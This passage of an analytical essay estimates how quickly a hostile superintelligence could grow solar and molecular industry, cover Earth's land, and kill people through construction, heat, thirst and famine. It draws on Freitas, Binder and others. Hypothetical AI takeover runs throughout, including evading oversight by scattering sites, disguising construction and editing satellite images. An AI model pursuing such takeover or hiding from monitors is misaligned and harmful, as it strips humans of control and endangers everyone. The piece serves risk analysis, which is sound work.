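Faster growth therefore makes the payback time longer, and the fastest sustainable growth satisfies:

1/r = A + B × r

Here A is the payback time if building factories took no energy, and B measures how much energy the factories tie up. For a 1,000-kilometre grid with batteries, A is 10.4 days and B is 154 days squared. These values give a growth rate of about 5.4% a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays add about three days to the doubling time, including waiting for sunrise before a new field of panels produces power and heating new furnaces slowly enough that their linings don't crack.

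| Solar power system | Energy payback time, factories not counted | Shortest doubling time, with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|
| Used on the spot, no batteries | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Used on the spot, with batteries | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Sent 1,000 km, no batteries | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| Sent 1,000 km, with batteries | 10.4 days | 16 days |

Even if materials take up to twelve days to travel from each step to the next, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month. With factories like today's, it is about 32 days for the grid with batteries.

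The figures are stated more precisely than the evidence justifies. Nobody makes double-layer perovskite panels on a large scale yet, and one of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. An AI model, Claude, helped with the design and estimated how light each factory could be and how quickly robots could build it. The calculation covers only the power supply. Computer chips and robots have longer supply chains and may take longer to double, so ten days to a month is the best case for the whole industry.

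The conclusion doesn't depend on any one of these details, because the energy required is spread over many materials. If the system doubled every 16 days, it would grow from using as much power as the world does today to covering all the land in about four and a half months. Starting from one hectare, it would take nearly a year and a half. This is extremely fast for ordinary materials and electrical engineering, but Bostrom's scenario is several times faster.

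### Bacteria, flies and rats

Populations of living things can double much faster than power grids. Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought use animals to estimate the fastest rate at which robot numbers could eventually double. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Bacteria are faster, but Davidson and Hadshar prefer animals with brains because bacteria may be too simple to build complex machines. They conclude that robot numbers might eventually double in days or weeks.

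Smaller organisms generally copy themselves faster. Freitas and Merkle plotted the replication times of 126 species and nine real or proposed machines against their mass. The trend is t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4), with t in seconds and M in kilograms. The formula gives about 53 minutes for a bacterium of a trillionth of a gram and nearly seven months for something that weighs a kilogram. A lunar factory that NASA studied in the early 1980s would have weighed 100 tonnes and copied itself in a year, a tenth of the time the formula gives.

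Smaller factories could double faster, partly because their parts have less far to move. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster* estimated that an automated machine shop at one-fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, since most of its processes would run five times as fast. Ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way.

Drexler's one-kilogram molecular factory would copy itself in an hour, about 5,000 times as fast as the trend predicts for its weight. This gap is weaker evidence against the design than it seems, because a kilogram of bacteria can double as quickly as one bacterium if each cell gets enough food, and nearly all the working parts of Drexler's factory are smaller than cells. Freitas and Merkle think molecular machines could copy themselves at least 10 to 100 times as efficiently as living things of the same size, but the machines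 would use more power for their size.

The objection about food is harder to answer, because bacteria, flies and rats mostly eat molecules that other organisms have already made. A fruit fly doesn't have to make its own sugar and amino acids from air, let alone extract metal from stone. Rapidly breeding animals show that complicated bodies can grow in days from rich food, but they are very weak evidence of how quickly machines could grow from raw materials.

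Plants and algae are a better comparison, because they start with sunlight, air and water. Duckweed doubles in about 1.5 to 4.5 days, and the fastest single-celled algae take only a couple of hours. But an industry made of algae couldn't generate electricity, hold up a large rigid structure or send energy a thousand kilometres. A floating cell uses its energy where it catches it, and its minerals come already dissolved. It also stops much of its growth at night, whereas a computing centre that stopped at night would lose half its operating time.

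An AI might combine the two kinds of growth by engineering organisms that multiply like insects and do the work of robots. That could produce a workforce very quickly. The workers would still have to build mines, smelters and power stations, and building these would take as much energy as it would with any other workforce.

### A molecular factory that runs on sunlight

Molecular factories could avoid some of these delays. Drexler's kilogram-sized factory would make finished parts directly, without smelters that take weeks to build. But it would still need a lot of power to run at the claimed speeds.

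Suppose that each kilogram of product takes 40 MJ to make, about the average for Binder's thin panel. That is not much more than the minimum for carbon taken from the air, because burning a kilogram of carbon to carbon dioxide releases about 33 MJ, and reversing the reaction takes at least as much. A factory that makes a kilogram per hour would use about 11 kilowatts. If panels supply 40 watts per square metre, a machine roughly 20 centimetres across would need about 280 square metres of them.

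The panels weigh 28 kilograms, so the factory needs 28 hours to make the panels for its successor and only one hour to make the successor itself. With compounding, the factory and its power supply together double in about 20 hours. A faster factory would barely shorten this time because it would need more panels. One that copied itself in six minutes would need ten times as many and would still take 28 hours to make them. The same limit applies to a factory that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, which is Drexler's estimate.

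Twenty hours would be just fast enough to cover all the land from one hectare in a month. But this estimate leaves out cables, batteries, mining and all other equipment, so it is close to the best this panel could do. A molecular factory might make a lighter panel, since the layers that absorb light are less than a micrometre thick and nearly all the rest provides strength and protection. It is unclear how thin a film could be and still survive wind and rain.

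Binder's conclusion about nanotechnology is more cautious and depends on how the AI uses the power. If the machines store energy overnight and move it across the country, they face nearly the same limits as the ordinary grid. Molecular factories could build batteries more precisely and make purer wire, but the bonds inside the batteries would be no stronger, and sending current over long distances would still take a lot of metal or a high voltage. Such an industry would take weeks to double. If each patch of ground instead runs only on the sunlight that falls on it, the thickness of the solar panels limits growth, and Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days.

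Purely local industry could provide some of the things an AI might want. For example, the AI could put small computers under every solar panel and let them stop at night. But a rocket launch site or a large smelter needs far more power than its own roof can supply. Local factories would also be limited to the elements in the air and soil around them, unless something brought in the rest.

### The cost of breaking rock

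Critics of the fastest estimates also object that small machines have no special way to avoid the energy needed to produce raw materials. Industrial equipment takes very roughly 100 MJ per kilogram to produce and handles 1 to 10 watts of power per kilogram. At 10 watts per kilogram, a machine needs about four months to process as much energy as it took to make. To copy itself in an hour with the same amount of energy, it would have to handle about 28,000 watts per kilogram.

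Molecular machines might well handle more power than ordinary ones, but they can't do much about the chemistry of extracting metals. Metals in rock are bonded to oxygen or sulphur, and a machine of any size has to break those bonds. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely improved on that. For copper, however, most of the work is digging up and crushing about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. A cleverer process could avoid much of that work, but it would still have to locate the copper within the rock.

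Duckweed partly answers this objection. It feeds on no other organism and still doubles in days, so rapid growth from simple ingredients is possible. But duckweed takes its carbon from the air and its minerals from water, so it doesn't have to break rock. A molecular industry built mostly from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen might grow similarly fast. One that needed large amounts of silicon, copper and iron would grow more slowly.

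The payback limit is weaker if the factories can use energy other than the sunlight they collect. Covering all the land with the thin panels would take about as much energy as humanity uses in a year, and the world's coal reserves contain dozens of times that much. But burning coal requires power stations, and Binder estimates that even at the physical limit, fossil and nuclear power would have payback times of days to weeks, much like solar. A molecular factory that could use fuel directly, as animals use food, might avoid building most of that equipment. It could then grow very quickly wherever there was coal, oil or forest, and slow down once the fuel ran out.

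Without a store of fuel, factories would have to double every five hours to spread from one hectare to all the land in a week. If building them took 40 MJ per kilogram, sunlight could power that growth only if the panels, factories and everything else averaged about 26 grams per square metre, a third of the weight of office paper. A doubling time of three days seems easier to defend for local molecular factories. It would allow about 14 times as much material per square metre, but covering the land would take about 100 days from one hectare, or 25 days starting with panels covering an area the size of Sweden.

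## Would heat, distance or materials slow construction, and would anyone notice?

In most of the growth calculations so far, factories double until they run out of land. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, looked for anything that would slow self-copying machines before then. His machines are microscopic and consume living things for carbon and energy. He estimates that one made of about 70 million atoms could copy itself in 100 seconds, and that its descendants, if unchecked, would use up the biosphere in about two hours. He finds that heat is a major obstacle, while distance and scarce elements are fairly minor ones. Bostrom's AI builds power stations and computers, so some of the results change, but the same method works.

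### Distance

A replicator that drifts on the wind at 10 metres per second needs about a month to reach the other side of the Earth. Releasing replicators in many places at once shortens this. Machines that spread at speed v from N evenly spaced sites need roughly √(A/N)/v to reach every part of the Earth's surface, where A is its area. Freitas gets three days for 100 sites, six hours for 10,000 and 40 minutes for a million. He suggests that aircraft could scatter the first machines like leaflets.

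An AI could do the same with small factories. It would have good reason to, because the area of a complex that can grow only at its edges increases with the square of time instead of doubling at a steady rate. To cover all the land in 30 days from one site, the edge would have to advance at 2.7 metres per second, about a jogger's pace. With 10,000 sites, each edge would have to advance only 2.3 kilometres a day.

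Freight is a harder problem. One kilogram of material for every square metre of land comes to 149 billion tonnes, and the world's ships carry about 12 billion tonnes of cargo a year. Binder estimates that moving a kilogram 1,000 kilometres takes about 0.3 megajoules (MJ), far less energy than making most materials takes. But ships, railways and ports would have to multiply as fast as the factories, so an AI trying to build quickly would use mostly nearby materials.

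### Freitas's heat balance

Nearly all the energy that machines use turns into waste heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins (K). The temperature is steady when the outgoing radiation equals the incoming sunlight plus the waste heat. In watts, Freitas's version is:

2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ = 1.75 × 10¹⁷ + waste heat

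Without waste heat, this gives a temperature of 281 K (8°C), several degrees below the Earth's real average. Freitas leaves out the greenhouse effect and the sunlight that the Earth reflects, and these two omissions partly cancel.

If the surface is allowed to warm by 4°C, to 285 K, there is room for about 10¹⁶ watts of waste heat, over 500 times the power humanity uses. The biosphere weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Freitas assumes that converting it releases 100 MJ per kilogram, which is Drexler's estimate for molecular manufacturing without special measures to save energy. Converting the whole biosphere would then release 5 × 10²³ joules. At 10¹⁶ watts, that would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

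A higher limit of 300 K (27°C) allows faster conversion, but the replicators reach it very early. If they copy themselves every 100 seconds, they give off all the heat the limit allows once they total 50 million tonnes, which is only 0.001% of the biomass. After that the total heat can't increase, so each of the roughly 17 remaining doublings takes twice as long as the one before. Freitas estimates that this stage takes seven months, but he doubles a figure that already includes the heat from the whole biosphere, so a little under four months is more accurate.

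These times depend directly on the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram. Drexler thinks 0.1 MJ per kilogram might be possible in theory, if nearly every step were reversible and so wasted almost no energy. The last doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling any water. Freitas knew of no design that came close, and plants and algae take in about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix. Freitas may also have overestimated the heat by multiplying the 100 MJ by the entire biomass, although by his own estimate only 23% of it could become machines. If the 100 MJ applied only to that part, the 20 months would shrink to under five.

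### How water vapour traps the heat

Freitas's formula can't be right for a planet with oceans. It lets the Earth lose any amount of heat by getting hot enough, but warming puts more water vapour into the air, which traps heat. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, explain that the Earth now absorbs and emits about 240 watts per square metre, and that a thick, moist atmosphere can emit only about 300. If the planet absorbs more than that, the surface keeps warming but the heat escaping to space doesn't increase. The warming stops only at about 1,400 K, by which time the whole ocean has evaporated.

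*The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026), a study of planets that tides heat from within, reports estimates of the runaway greenhouse limit ranging from 280 to 310 watts per square metre. Its calculations treat this internal heat the same as absorbed sunlight, and there is no reason to treat heat from machines differently. In the three-dimensional climate model in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013), the runaway begins when average incoming sunlight reaches 375 watts per square metre, compared with 341 today. Since the Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight, it would then be absorbing about 24 watts per square metre more than it does now.

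Together, these figures allow 24 to 70 extra watts per square metre, or about 1.2 to 3.6 × 10¹⁶ watts for the whole Earth. Freitas's 300 K limit allows 5.2 × 10¹⁶. If machines gave off that much heat permanently, the Earth would eventually lose its oceans instead of settling at 300 K, though this would take thousands of years because there is so much water to heat. Freitas's formula therefore overestimates how much heat machines could give off in the long run, and underestimates how much they could give off in the first few months, before the air and sea have had time to warm up.

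### Thirty days of construction

An AI building over land only has to cover the ground, and can do so thinly, while Freitas's replicators process the entire biosphere. Suppose the AI builds over all the land in 30 days. The heat this releases can be compared with the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which is about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts.

Binder's thin solar film takes about 4 MJ per square metre to make. Covering the land with it would release heat at an average of 2.3 × 10¹⁴ watts over the month, or about 0.2% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Building one kilogram of molecular machinery per square metre, at 100 MJ per kilogram, would release heat equal to about 5% of absorbed sunlight. At 100 kilograms per square metre, the heat would be nearly five times the absorbed sunlight.

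Peak heat output is much higher than these averages. A project that starts on one hectare and doubles every 21 hours does half of its construction in the last 21 hours. At the end, it gives off heat at about 23 times its average rate for the month.

| Construction on all land | Energy per square metre | Average heat over 30 days, compared with absorbed sunlight | Peak heat | Time for panels on all land to supply the energy |
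|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin solar film | 4 MJ | 0.2% | 4% | 28 hours |
| 1 kg per square metre at 100 MJ/kg | 100 MJ | 5% | 110% | 29 days |
| 100 kg per square metre at 100 MJ/kg | 10,000 MJ | 470% | 110 times | 8 years |

The last column assumes that panels already cover all the land and deliver 40 watts per square metre. Even then, a solar-powered AI would need eight years for the heaviest case. Freitas works out a similar example with "gray lichens", replicators that run on sunlight and consist of elements common in rock, such as silicon, aluminium and iron. They would take about 2.6 years to turn the top centimetre of the land into machinery, or about 34 kilograms per square metre.

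The heat released by construction depends on the material as well as its weight. In Binder's figures, concrete takes only 0.8 MJ per kilogram, so 100 kilograms of it need less energy than one kilogram of molecular machinery. An AI could pour a lot of foundations in a month, but it couldn't cover the land with 100 kilograms per square metre of finely structured machinery in that time unless it made the machinery much more efficiently than Freitas assumes.

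The amount of heating also depends on the energy source. Fuel and nuclear power release heat that would otherwise have stayed stored in atoms and molecules. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, and add heat only because they are darker than the ground. If land reflects 20% of sunlight and panels reflect 5%, covering all the land with panels would add about 8 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole Earth. That is roughly twice the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. It would eventually warm the planet by several degrees but would hardly interfere with a month of building.

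With fuel or nuclear power, the one-kilogram case would release enough heat to warm all the air by 3°C if none escaped. The 100-kilogram case would warm it by about 300°C. The sea could absorb that much heat with an average rise of only a quarter of a degree, but if the cooling water warmed by 10°C in the machines, the AI would have to pump about 65,000 times the flow of the Amazon.

An AI that didn't care about living things would still have reasons to keep its machinery cool. Heat would make the machinery unreliable long before destroying it. Freitas quotes error rates for a molecular force sensor of 0.2% at 300 K, 3% at 500 K and 16% at 1,000 K. Any diamond parts would burn in air at somewhere between 870 and 1,070 K.

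### Boiling the oceans

In the ending of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the AI uses so much power that it boils the oceans by using them as coolant. The oceans contain about 1.36 × 10²¹ kilograms of water. Heating a kilogram of seawater to 100°C and evaporating it takes about 2.7 MJ, so evaporating all of it takes about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules. At 10¹⁸ watts, or 55,000 times humanity's power use, this would take 115 years even if no heat escaped into space. At 10²⁰ watts, it would take about 14 months.

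Goldblatt and Watson point out that steam from the oceans would add to the air pressure and raise the boiling point above 100°C, so some liquid ocean would remain until the water reached 374°C. This makes little difference to the total energy.

Solar power can't supply energy at anything like these rates. Even if the oceans absorbed and kept all the sunlight the Earth intercepts, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, they would take about 660 years to evaporate. Conventional fuels could supply energy faster but would run out almost immediately. The world's coal, oil, gas and uranium together hold enough energy to warm the oceans by about a tenth of a degree, according to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026).

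Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that fusing the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in seawater would release about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, over 4,000 times the energy needed to evaporate the oceans. How fast an AI could release this energy would depend on the number of reactors and how much heat they could withstand, not on the supply of sunlight.

Nachtrieb and Smith also calculate a "Kelvin limit", the power use at which waste heat would keep the Earth's surface at 100°C. Starting from today's average temperature, their formula gives about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. But the formula leaves out water vapour, and under the moist-atmosphere limits above, the Earth would start to lose its oceans at a sixth of that power or less. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) uses simple models of Earth-like planets and also finds that exponential growth in energy use would eventually leave them without liquid water.

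The faster boiling scenario is much harder to believe than the slower one. At 10²⁰ watts, the AI would produce as much heat as 33 billion large nuclear reactors, or more than 200 for every square kilometre of land. Once the water was gone, the Earth would have to reach about 1,360 K to radiate that heat into space. Few machines and no ordinary computer chips would survive. An AI with that much power would probably do better to launch most of its hardware into space and spread it over a larger area to cool.

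It could also offset its own heat by blocking sunlight. Goldblatt and Watson discuss sunshades in space as a way for people to prevent a runaway greenhouse, but an AI could use them to release more heat. If it blocked all the sunlight, it could release 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts without making the Earth any warmer than it is now.

### Scarce elements

Sulphur is the scarcest element for Freitas's replicators. The designs he looked at are about 4% to 8% sulphur by weight, while the human body, which he uses as a sample of living matter, is 0.2%. A replicator might have to process up to 41 times its weight in living matter to collect enough. If the copying time increased in proportion, it would go from 100 seconds to about 70 minutes. Shortages of nitrogen, phosphorus and fluorine could also slow copying, but Freitas thinks a careful designer could avoid most of the delay.

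Builders that take their carbon from the air, as trees do, would be limited by the roughly 900 billion tonnes it contains. Using one kilogram of carbon for every square metre of Earth's land would take about a sixth of that, and using 100 kilograms would take more than 16 times the total. The AI could get the rest from coal or from carbon dioxide dissolved in the sea, but then it would have to mine, pump and transport it.

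Solar panels and their wiring need rarer elements. Binder calculated how much of each it would take to cover all the land with the fast-copying solar power system. The table below gives amounts in millions of tonnes. Reserves are what miners could extract profitably today, while resources also include poorer and less certain deposits.

| Element | Needed | Reserves | Resources | Possible way round the shortage |
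|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 18 | 0.19 at most | not given | Solar cells without caesium |
| Iodine | 541 | 6.3 | over 90,000 | Extraction from seawater |
| Tin | 74 | 6 | not given | Other metal oxides, such as titanium dioxide |
| Nickel | 1,546 | 140 | 350 or more | Fewer batteries, or a different kind |
| Copper | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 | Aluminium wiring |
| Lead | 361 | 95 | 2,000 or more | Poorer deposits |
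| Iron | 164,000 | 87,000 | 260,000 or more | Poorer deposits |

Caesium and iodine run short first, before the panels deliver 100 terawatts, which is less than 2% of the final total. Binder doesn't consider either a serious obstacle, because seawater contains plenty of iodine and the cells could probably do without caesium.

Binder also says that copper would become a limit only after panels covered most of the land, but the table suggests it would become one sooner. The listed copper resources would run out when panels covered a little under 30% of the land, and the listed nickel resources at less than a quarter. Nearly all the nickel is for batteries, so an AI willing to stop work at night would need very little of it.

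Copper exists in ordinary rock too, at about 60 grams per tonne. The solar installation needs about 35 grams for each square metre of land, roughly as much as the top 22 centimetres of rock beneath it contain. But if the energy needed to extract copper rises in proportion to the amount of rock processed, getting those 35 grams would take about 110 MJ. A square metre of panel would need a month to produce that much energy, so an industry that depended on such copper couldn't double every few days. Aluminium is a much better option because it makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust and already carries the current in most long-distance power lines.

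None of these shortages would stop solar panels from spreading, though each could force the AI to redesign something. The same is less certain for computers and robots, which use many elements that aren't in Binder's table.

### Would the heat give the machines away?

Freitas thought people would detect replicators early, because fast ones would warm the planet and slow ones would take long enough for someone to find them by other means. He judged 4°C of warming to be close to the threshold for immediate detection by climate measurements, and he thought 20 months would be plenty of time to respond. Very slow replicators might not even outpace regrowth, which would require removing between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass every year.

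He recommended that infrared satellites watch the whole Earth constantly for hot spots, and that people or machines sample the soil, sea and air for replicators. He also showed that replicators spread over the seabed could be detected by the warming of the water just above it once there were about 20,000 tonnes of them, when they had used less than a billionth of the ocean's carbon.

The programmer Hal Finney quickly found a problem with the argument about warming. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to a mailing list, Finney (2000) imagined that someone had spread billions or trillions of replicators around the world before any of them started to multiply. They then multiply as fast as they can, without trying to stay below 4°C of warming. When they reach that threshold, they have converted only about 0.0001% of the biomass. Finney calculated that six or seven more doublings would give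 off enough heat to bring the surface to 100°C. (Without his rounding, it is between five and six.) At 100 seconds each, that is "a matter of minutes". Everything would be dead by then, although converting the rest of the biosphere would take another three weeks.

Finney's minutes refer to the rise in heat output, and the temperature would rise more slowly. With Freitas's heat capacities, the plants and replicators would take about 80 minutes to reach 100°C at that power, and the air about two weeks. This delay doesn't save Freitas's argument, because it would also delay detection. At the power that would eventually warm the planet by 4°C, the air would take more than three weeks to warm by that much, even if no heat escaped. Replicators that double every 100 seconds would have far exceeded that power before any thermometer showed the warming. Satellites that measure infrared radiation would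 detect the heat sooner, especially if they could pick out small hot spots, though Finney doubted that they could if the replicators were spread out enough.

Peter McCluskey (2000), replying on another mailing list in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, thought the replicators could also avoid the heat limit. He suggested that they could break down living matter with gentle chemistry first and switch to hotter methods later, or carry heat away from where they were feeding. His best idea was that a replicator could turn 10% of the nearby biomass into copies of itself and kill the other 90%, storing it for later. Destruction could then spread about ten times as fast as Freitas calculated. McCluskey argued that the real limit is the energy needed to disable living things, which could be far less than the energy needed to rebuild them as machines.

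This applies even more strongly to construction, since an AI that wants the land doesn't need to convert what grows on it. Solar-powered construction would be very hard to detect with Freitas's heat alarm. A field of panels in the Sahara is a little warmer than sand, but that wouldn't distinguish it from an ordinary solar farm.

Cameras are a better way to notice construction. Commercial satellites photograph nearly all of the Earth's land every day, in enough detail to show a one-hectare building site. Suppose construction starts on a single hectare and doubles every 21 hours, covering all the land in about 30 days. It would cover 100 square kilometres by about day 12, leaving 18 days to respond. If nobody reacted until it covered 1% of the land, less than six days would remain. An AI could hide the early stages by starting at thousands of small sites or by disguising them. Binder compares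 the thin solar film to the plastic sheeting that farmers spread over their fields. An AI that is good at hacking might also edit the photographs.

### A black sky in two days

In Freitas's fastest scenario, replicators made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen float in the atmosphere, run on sunlight and take their materials from the air. Ultraviolet light would damage them, so he gives each one a graphite shield. The smallest shielded design that survives long enough has a radius of 275 nanometres and copies itself in about 46 minutes.

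Freitas calculates, ignoring the time needed to spread out, that the descendants of one such replicator would block 1% of the sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after two days. People who noticed the dimming at 1% would have about three and a half hours before the sky went dark. Growth would then stop being exponential, because the replicators would shade each other. Freitas estimates that they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air, but he underestimated the amount of carbon, and about four months is more accurate.

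Yudkowsky and Soares cite this calculation on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, but they say the replicators would black out the sky in under three days "while also consuming the entire biosphere". Freitas's airborne replicators get their carbon from the air rather than from the biosphere, and they have used well under 1% of the air's carbon by the time the sky is blacked out.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares also dispute that Freitas found a speed limit. They argue that his replicators are mostly shielding by mass because he adopted Drexler's cautious assumption that a single radiation hit would disable one. A sturdier design would need less shielding and could copy itself faster. They conclude that the minimum time to consume the biosphere, starting from a single replicator, might be three hours or thirty days, but is "almost surely not three years".

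Shielding greatly slows Freitas's replicator. The working core has a radius of only 59 nanometres, and the shield makes up about 99% of the replicator's volume. By his formulas, an unshielded core would copy itself in about ten minutes, and its descendants would darken the sky in about 11 hours, going from 1% to full darkness in the last 45 minutes. Any real replicator would need some protection, but a better design could plausibly darken the sky in less than two days.

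The footnote is much less convincing about the biosphere, because the heat limit doesn't depend on shielding. To convert the biosphere in three hours at 100 MJ per kilogram, replicators would have to release almost 400 times as much heat as the sunlight the Earth absorbs. A three-hour timeline would require chemistry that wastes a thousandth as much energy, or a strategy like McCluskey's of killing first and converting later. Replicators starting from one place would also have to cross 20,000 kilometres in that time, at an average of nearly two kilometres per second. Wind can't carry them that fast, so they would need rockets.

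### Could anyone stop it?

Freitas proposed filtering airborne replicators out of the atmosphere with tiny robots that don't copy themselves. Aircraft or rockets would release 88 kilograms of these robots above each of a million sites around the world. Each robot would unfold a piece of mesh fine enough to catch the replicators, and together they would sink through the atmosphere and filter all of it in about a day. He argued that defenders generally have some advantages: they can build up stocks before an attack, their machines don't have to copy themselves, and it is usually easier to destroy a complicated machine than to build one.

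These advantages assume that both sides have equally good technology. In Freitas's most ambitious example, monitoring robots enter every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year to look for intruders. Finney objected that this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that replicators could destroy the world ten times over before anyone built it. McCluskey noted that early warning often isn't enough, as with AIDS, wildfires and military invasions.

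Freitas and Merkle later said that effective defences should be possible but would take a lot of work. They wanted governments to ban free-roaming replicators, and they wanted responsible groups to develop countermeasures early. The computer scientist Bill Joy, who had called for people to give up this kind of research, had responded to Freitas's paper in 2000 by objecting that a worldwide shield of defensive nanomachines would itself be "outlandishly dangerous".

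Against a superintelligence, defenders would be in a much worse position than in any of these exchanges. Only the AI would have molecular factories, and it would probably have designed any nanomachines the defenders had. They might still bomb a 100-square-kilometre site if it were the only one and they found it by day 12. If there were 10,000 sites, they would have to destroy nearly all of them, because a single surviving site, doubling every 21 hours, would make up the loss in about 12 days.

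The best time to act is before open construction begins, when there is also the least to see. If manufacturing took 100 MJ per kilogram, a one-kilogram molecular factory that makes its own weight in product every hour would use about 28 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten kitchen ovens. A thousand of them in a warehouse would use 28 megawatts, less than many data centres, so their heat would be unlikely to stand out in infrared satellite images.

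## How would the construction kill people?

If nobody finds the factories in time, what kills people depends mostly on how fast the AI builds. People die after about three days without water or a month or two without food, and the world's food stores would delay hunger by several more months. If the AI covers the land in a month, most people will lose their homes before they have time to starve.

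### The last few days

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) counts 13 billion hectares of land outside Antarctica. A built area that starts at one hectare and doubles every day would cover all of it in about 34 days. After 20 days, it would be about the size of Lebanon, which is less than a hundredth of one percent of that land.

| Time before the land is full | Share of land covered | Area of similar size |
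|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.8% | Egypt |
| 5 days | 3% | The European Union |
| 3 days | 12.5% | All the world's cropland |
| 1 day | 50% | Asia and South America together |

If the AI scattered its sites evenly among the places where people live, seven in eight people would still have their homes three days before the end. Half of all people, about four billion, would lose theirs in the final 24 hours. Most of them would have seen the construction on the news for a week or two before it was visible from their homes.

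The construction probably wouldn't spread evenly, though. Flat, sunny ground near water and power lines is good for factories and solar fields, but people also farm there. FAO counts nearly 4.8 billion hectares of farmland, most of it pasture. Crops grow on only 12% of the world's land, or about 0.19 hectares per person, a quarter of a football pitch. An AI that started with cropland would have taken all of it three days before it covered the rest of the land.

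Whether people die as soon as the construction reaches them depends on what the AI builds. Binder's solar film is thin enough to cut with scissors, and an AI that wanted only the film might go around houses instead of clearing them, leaving the occupants surrounded by plastic with only the food they had at home. Digging foundations for power stations and computing centres would kill people who couldn't get out of the way. Cities would also attract an AI that was short of metal, because they are full of copper and steel that is already refined.

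### Water and food

People stranded in a city would run out of water first. Taps depend on pumps and treatment plants, which depend on electricity, so a city could lose its supply within a day or so of the AI taking over the grid.

The AI might also want fresh water for cooling. Farming takes 72% of the fresh water that people use, according to Down To Earth's *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable*, and cooling machinery could take far more. If panels covered all the land, they would supply 6,000 terawatts. Removing that much heat by evaporation would take about 79,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, roughly twice what all the world's rivers carry. Even 5% of that power would require about as much water as people now withdraw in total. But the AI could cool machines near the coast with seawater and others with air, so it wouldn't have to drain every river.

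Food would last much longer. *The largest crop production shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that if production stopped tomorrow, the world's stocks would last just under a year, while stocks in Africa and parts of Asia would last about six months. Wheat could run out in two to three months if production stopped when stocks were low.

Cereal stocks alone would last about four months at the current rate of use. FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) puts them at 32.4% of a year's use, which includes grain for animals and fuel. *Global food prices fall 1.3% in November* (Ali, 2026) reports a later FAO forecast that stocks will reach a record 979.9 million tonnes by the end of the 2027 seasons. If people ate all of it, at about 600 grams a day each, it would feed everyone for six and a half months. That assumes someone could still deliver it, but grain stored in Kansas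 couldn't reach Lagos once the ports were gone.

If the built area doubles every day, few people would starve, because construction would finish long before food ran out. The same is largely true if the area doubles every month, since evenly spread construction would leave half of all farmland in use until the last month.

Hunger becomes the main danger if the construction's area doubles only once a year. Three years before the land was full, harvests would be about an eighth smaller, a loss unprecedented in modern records. Jehn and colleagues find only one year since 1961 in which world crop production fell more than 5% below its trend. If nobody changed their diet, cereal stocks would run out a little over two years before the land was full. People could put off general famine until about the last year by eating the crops they now feed to animals, since only 55% of crop calories reach people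 directly. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an ending of this kind, in which machines cover farmland with solar panels and most of the remaining people starve within a few years after farming ends.

### Heat

Heat could kill people well away from any building site. The usual measure of the danger is the wet-bulb temperature, which a thermometer shows when its bulb is wrapped in wet cloth. This is the lowest temperature evaporation can cool something to. People in hot air lose heat mainly by sweating, so the wet-bulb temperature also limits how cool their skin can get.

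In 2010, the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber put the theoretical limit for human survival at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. The inside of the body is at about 37°C and has to lose heat through slightly cooler skin, which they took to be at 35°C. At that wet-bulb temperature, even someone naked and soaked in sweat can't keep their skin that cool, so their body temperature rises until they die.

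Later experiments found lower limits. *Why not 35°C?* (Vecellio, Huber and Kenney, 2024) discusses tests at Penn State University in which healthy young adults doing light activity could not keep their body temperature steady above about 30.6°C in humid air. Their skin warmed to between 36°C and 38.5°C, they sweated less than the theory assumes, and they wore clothes. They also came from a mild climate, so people used to heat might manage somewhat better. *How hot is too hot for people?* (Filingeri and Koch Esteves, 2025) gives a similar limit for a lightly active young adult, at an air temperature of 39.5°C and 50% humidity.

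Passing the limit doesn't kill anyone immediately. In *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) estimated the limit for each of 12 volunteers, which averaged a wet-bulb temperature of about 32.3°C, and then exposed them to conditions above and below it for up to nine hours. Many couldn't finish the hotter session, at 42°C and 57% humidity, according to Rizk in *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*. In that session, at a wet-bulb temperature of about 33.7°C, the volunteers' body temperature rose continuously, and the researchers projected that it would reach the level of heat stroke within ten hours. At about 30.9°C it also rose, but so slowly that they projected heat stroke would take more than a day.

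A natural heatwave usually eases at night, which gives the body time to recover. Machinery that runs around the clock would keep giving off waste heat overnight, so people who can survive an afternoon at a wet-bulb temperature of 31°C might die after a few days of it.

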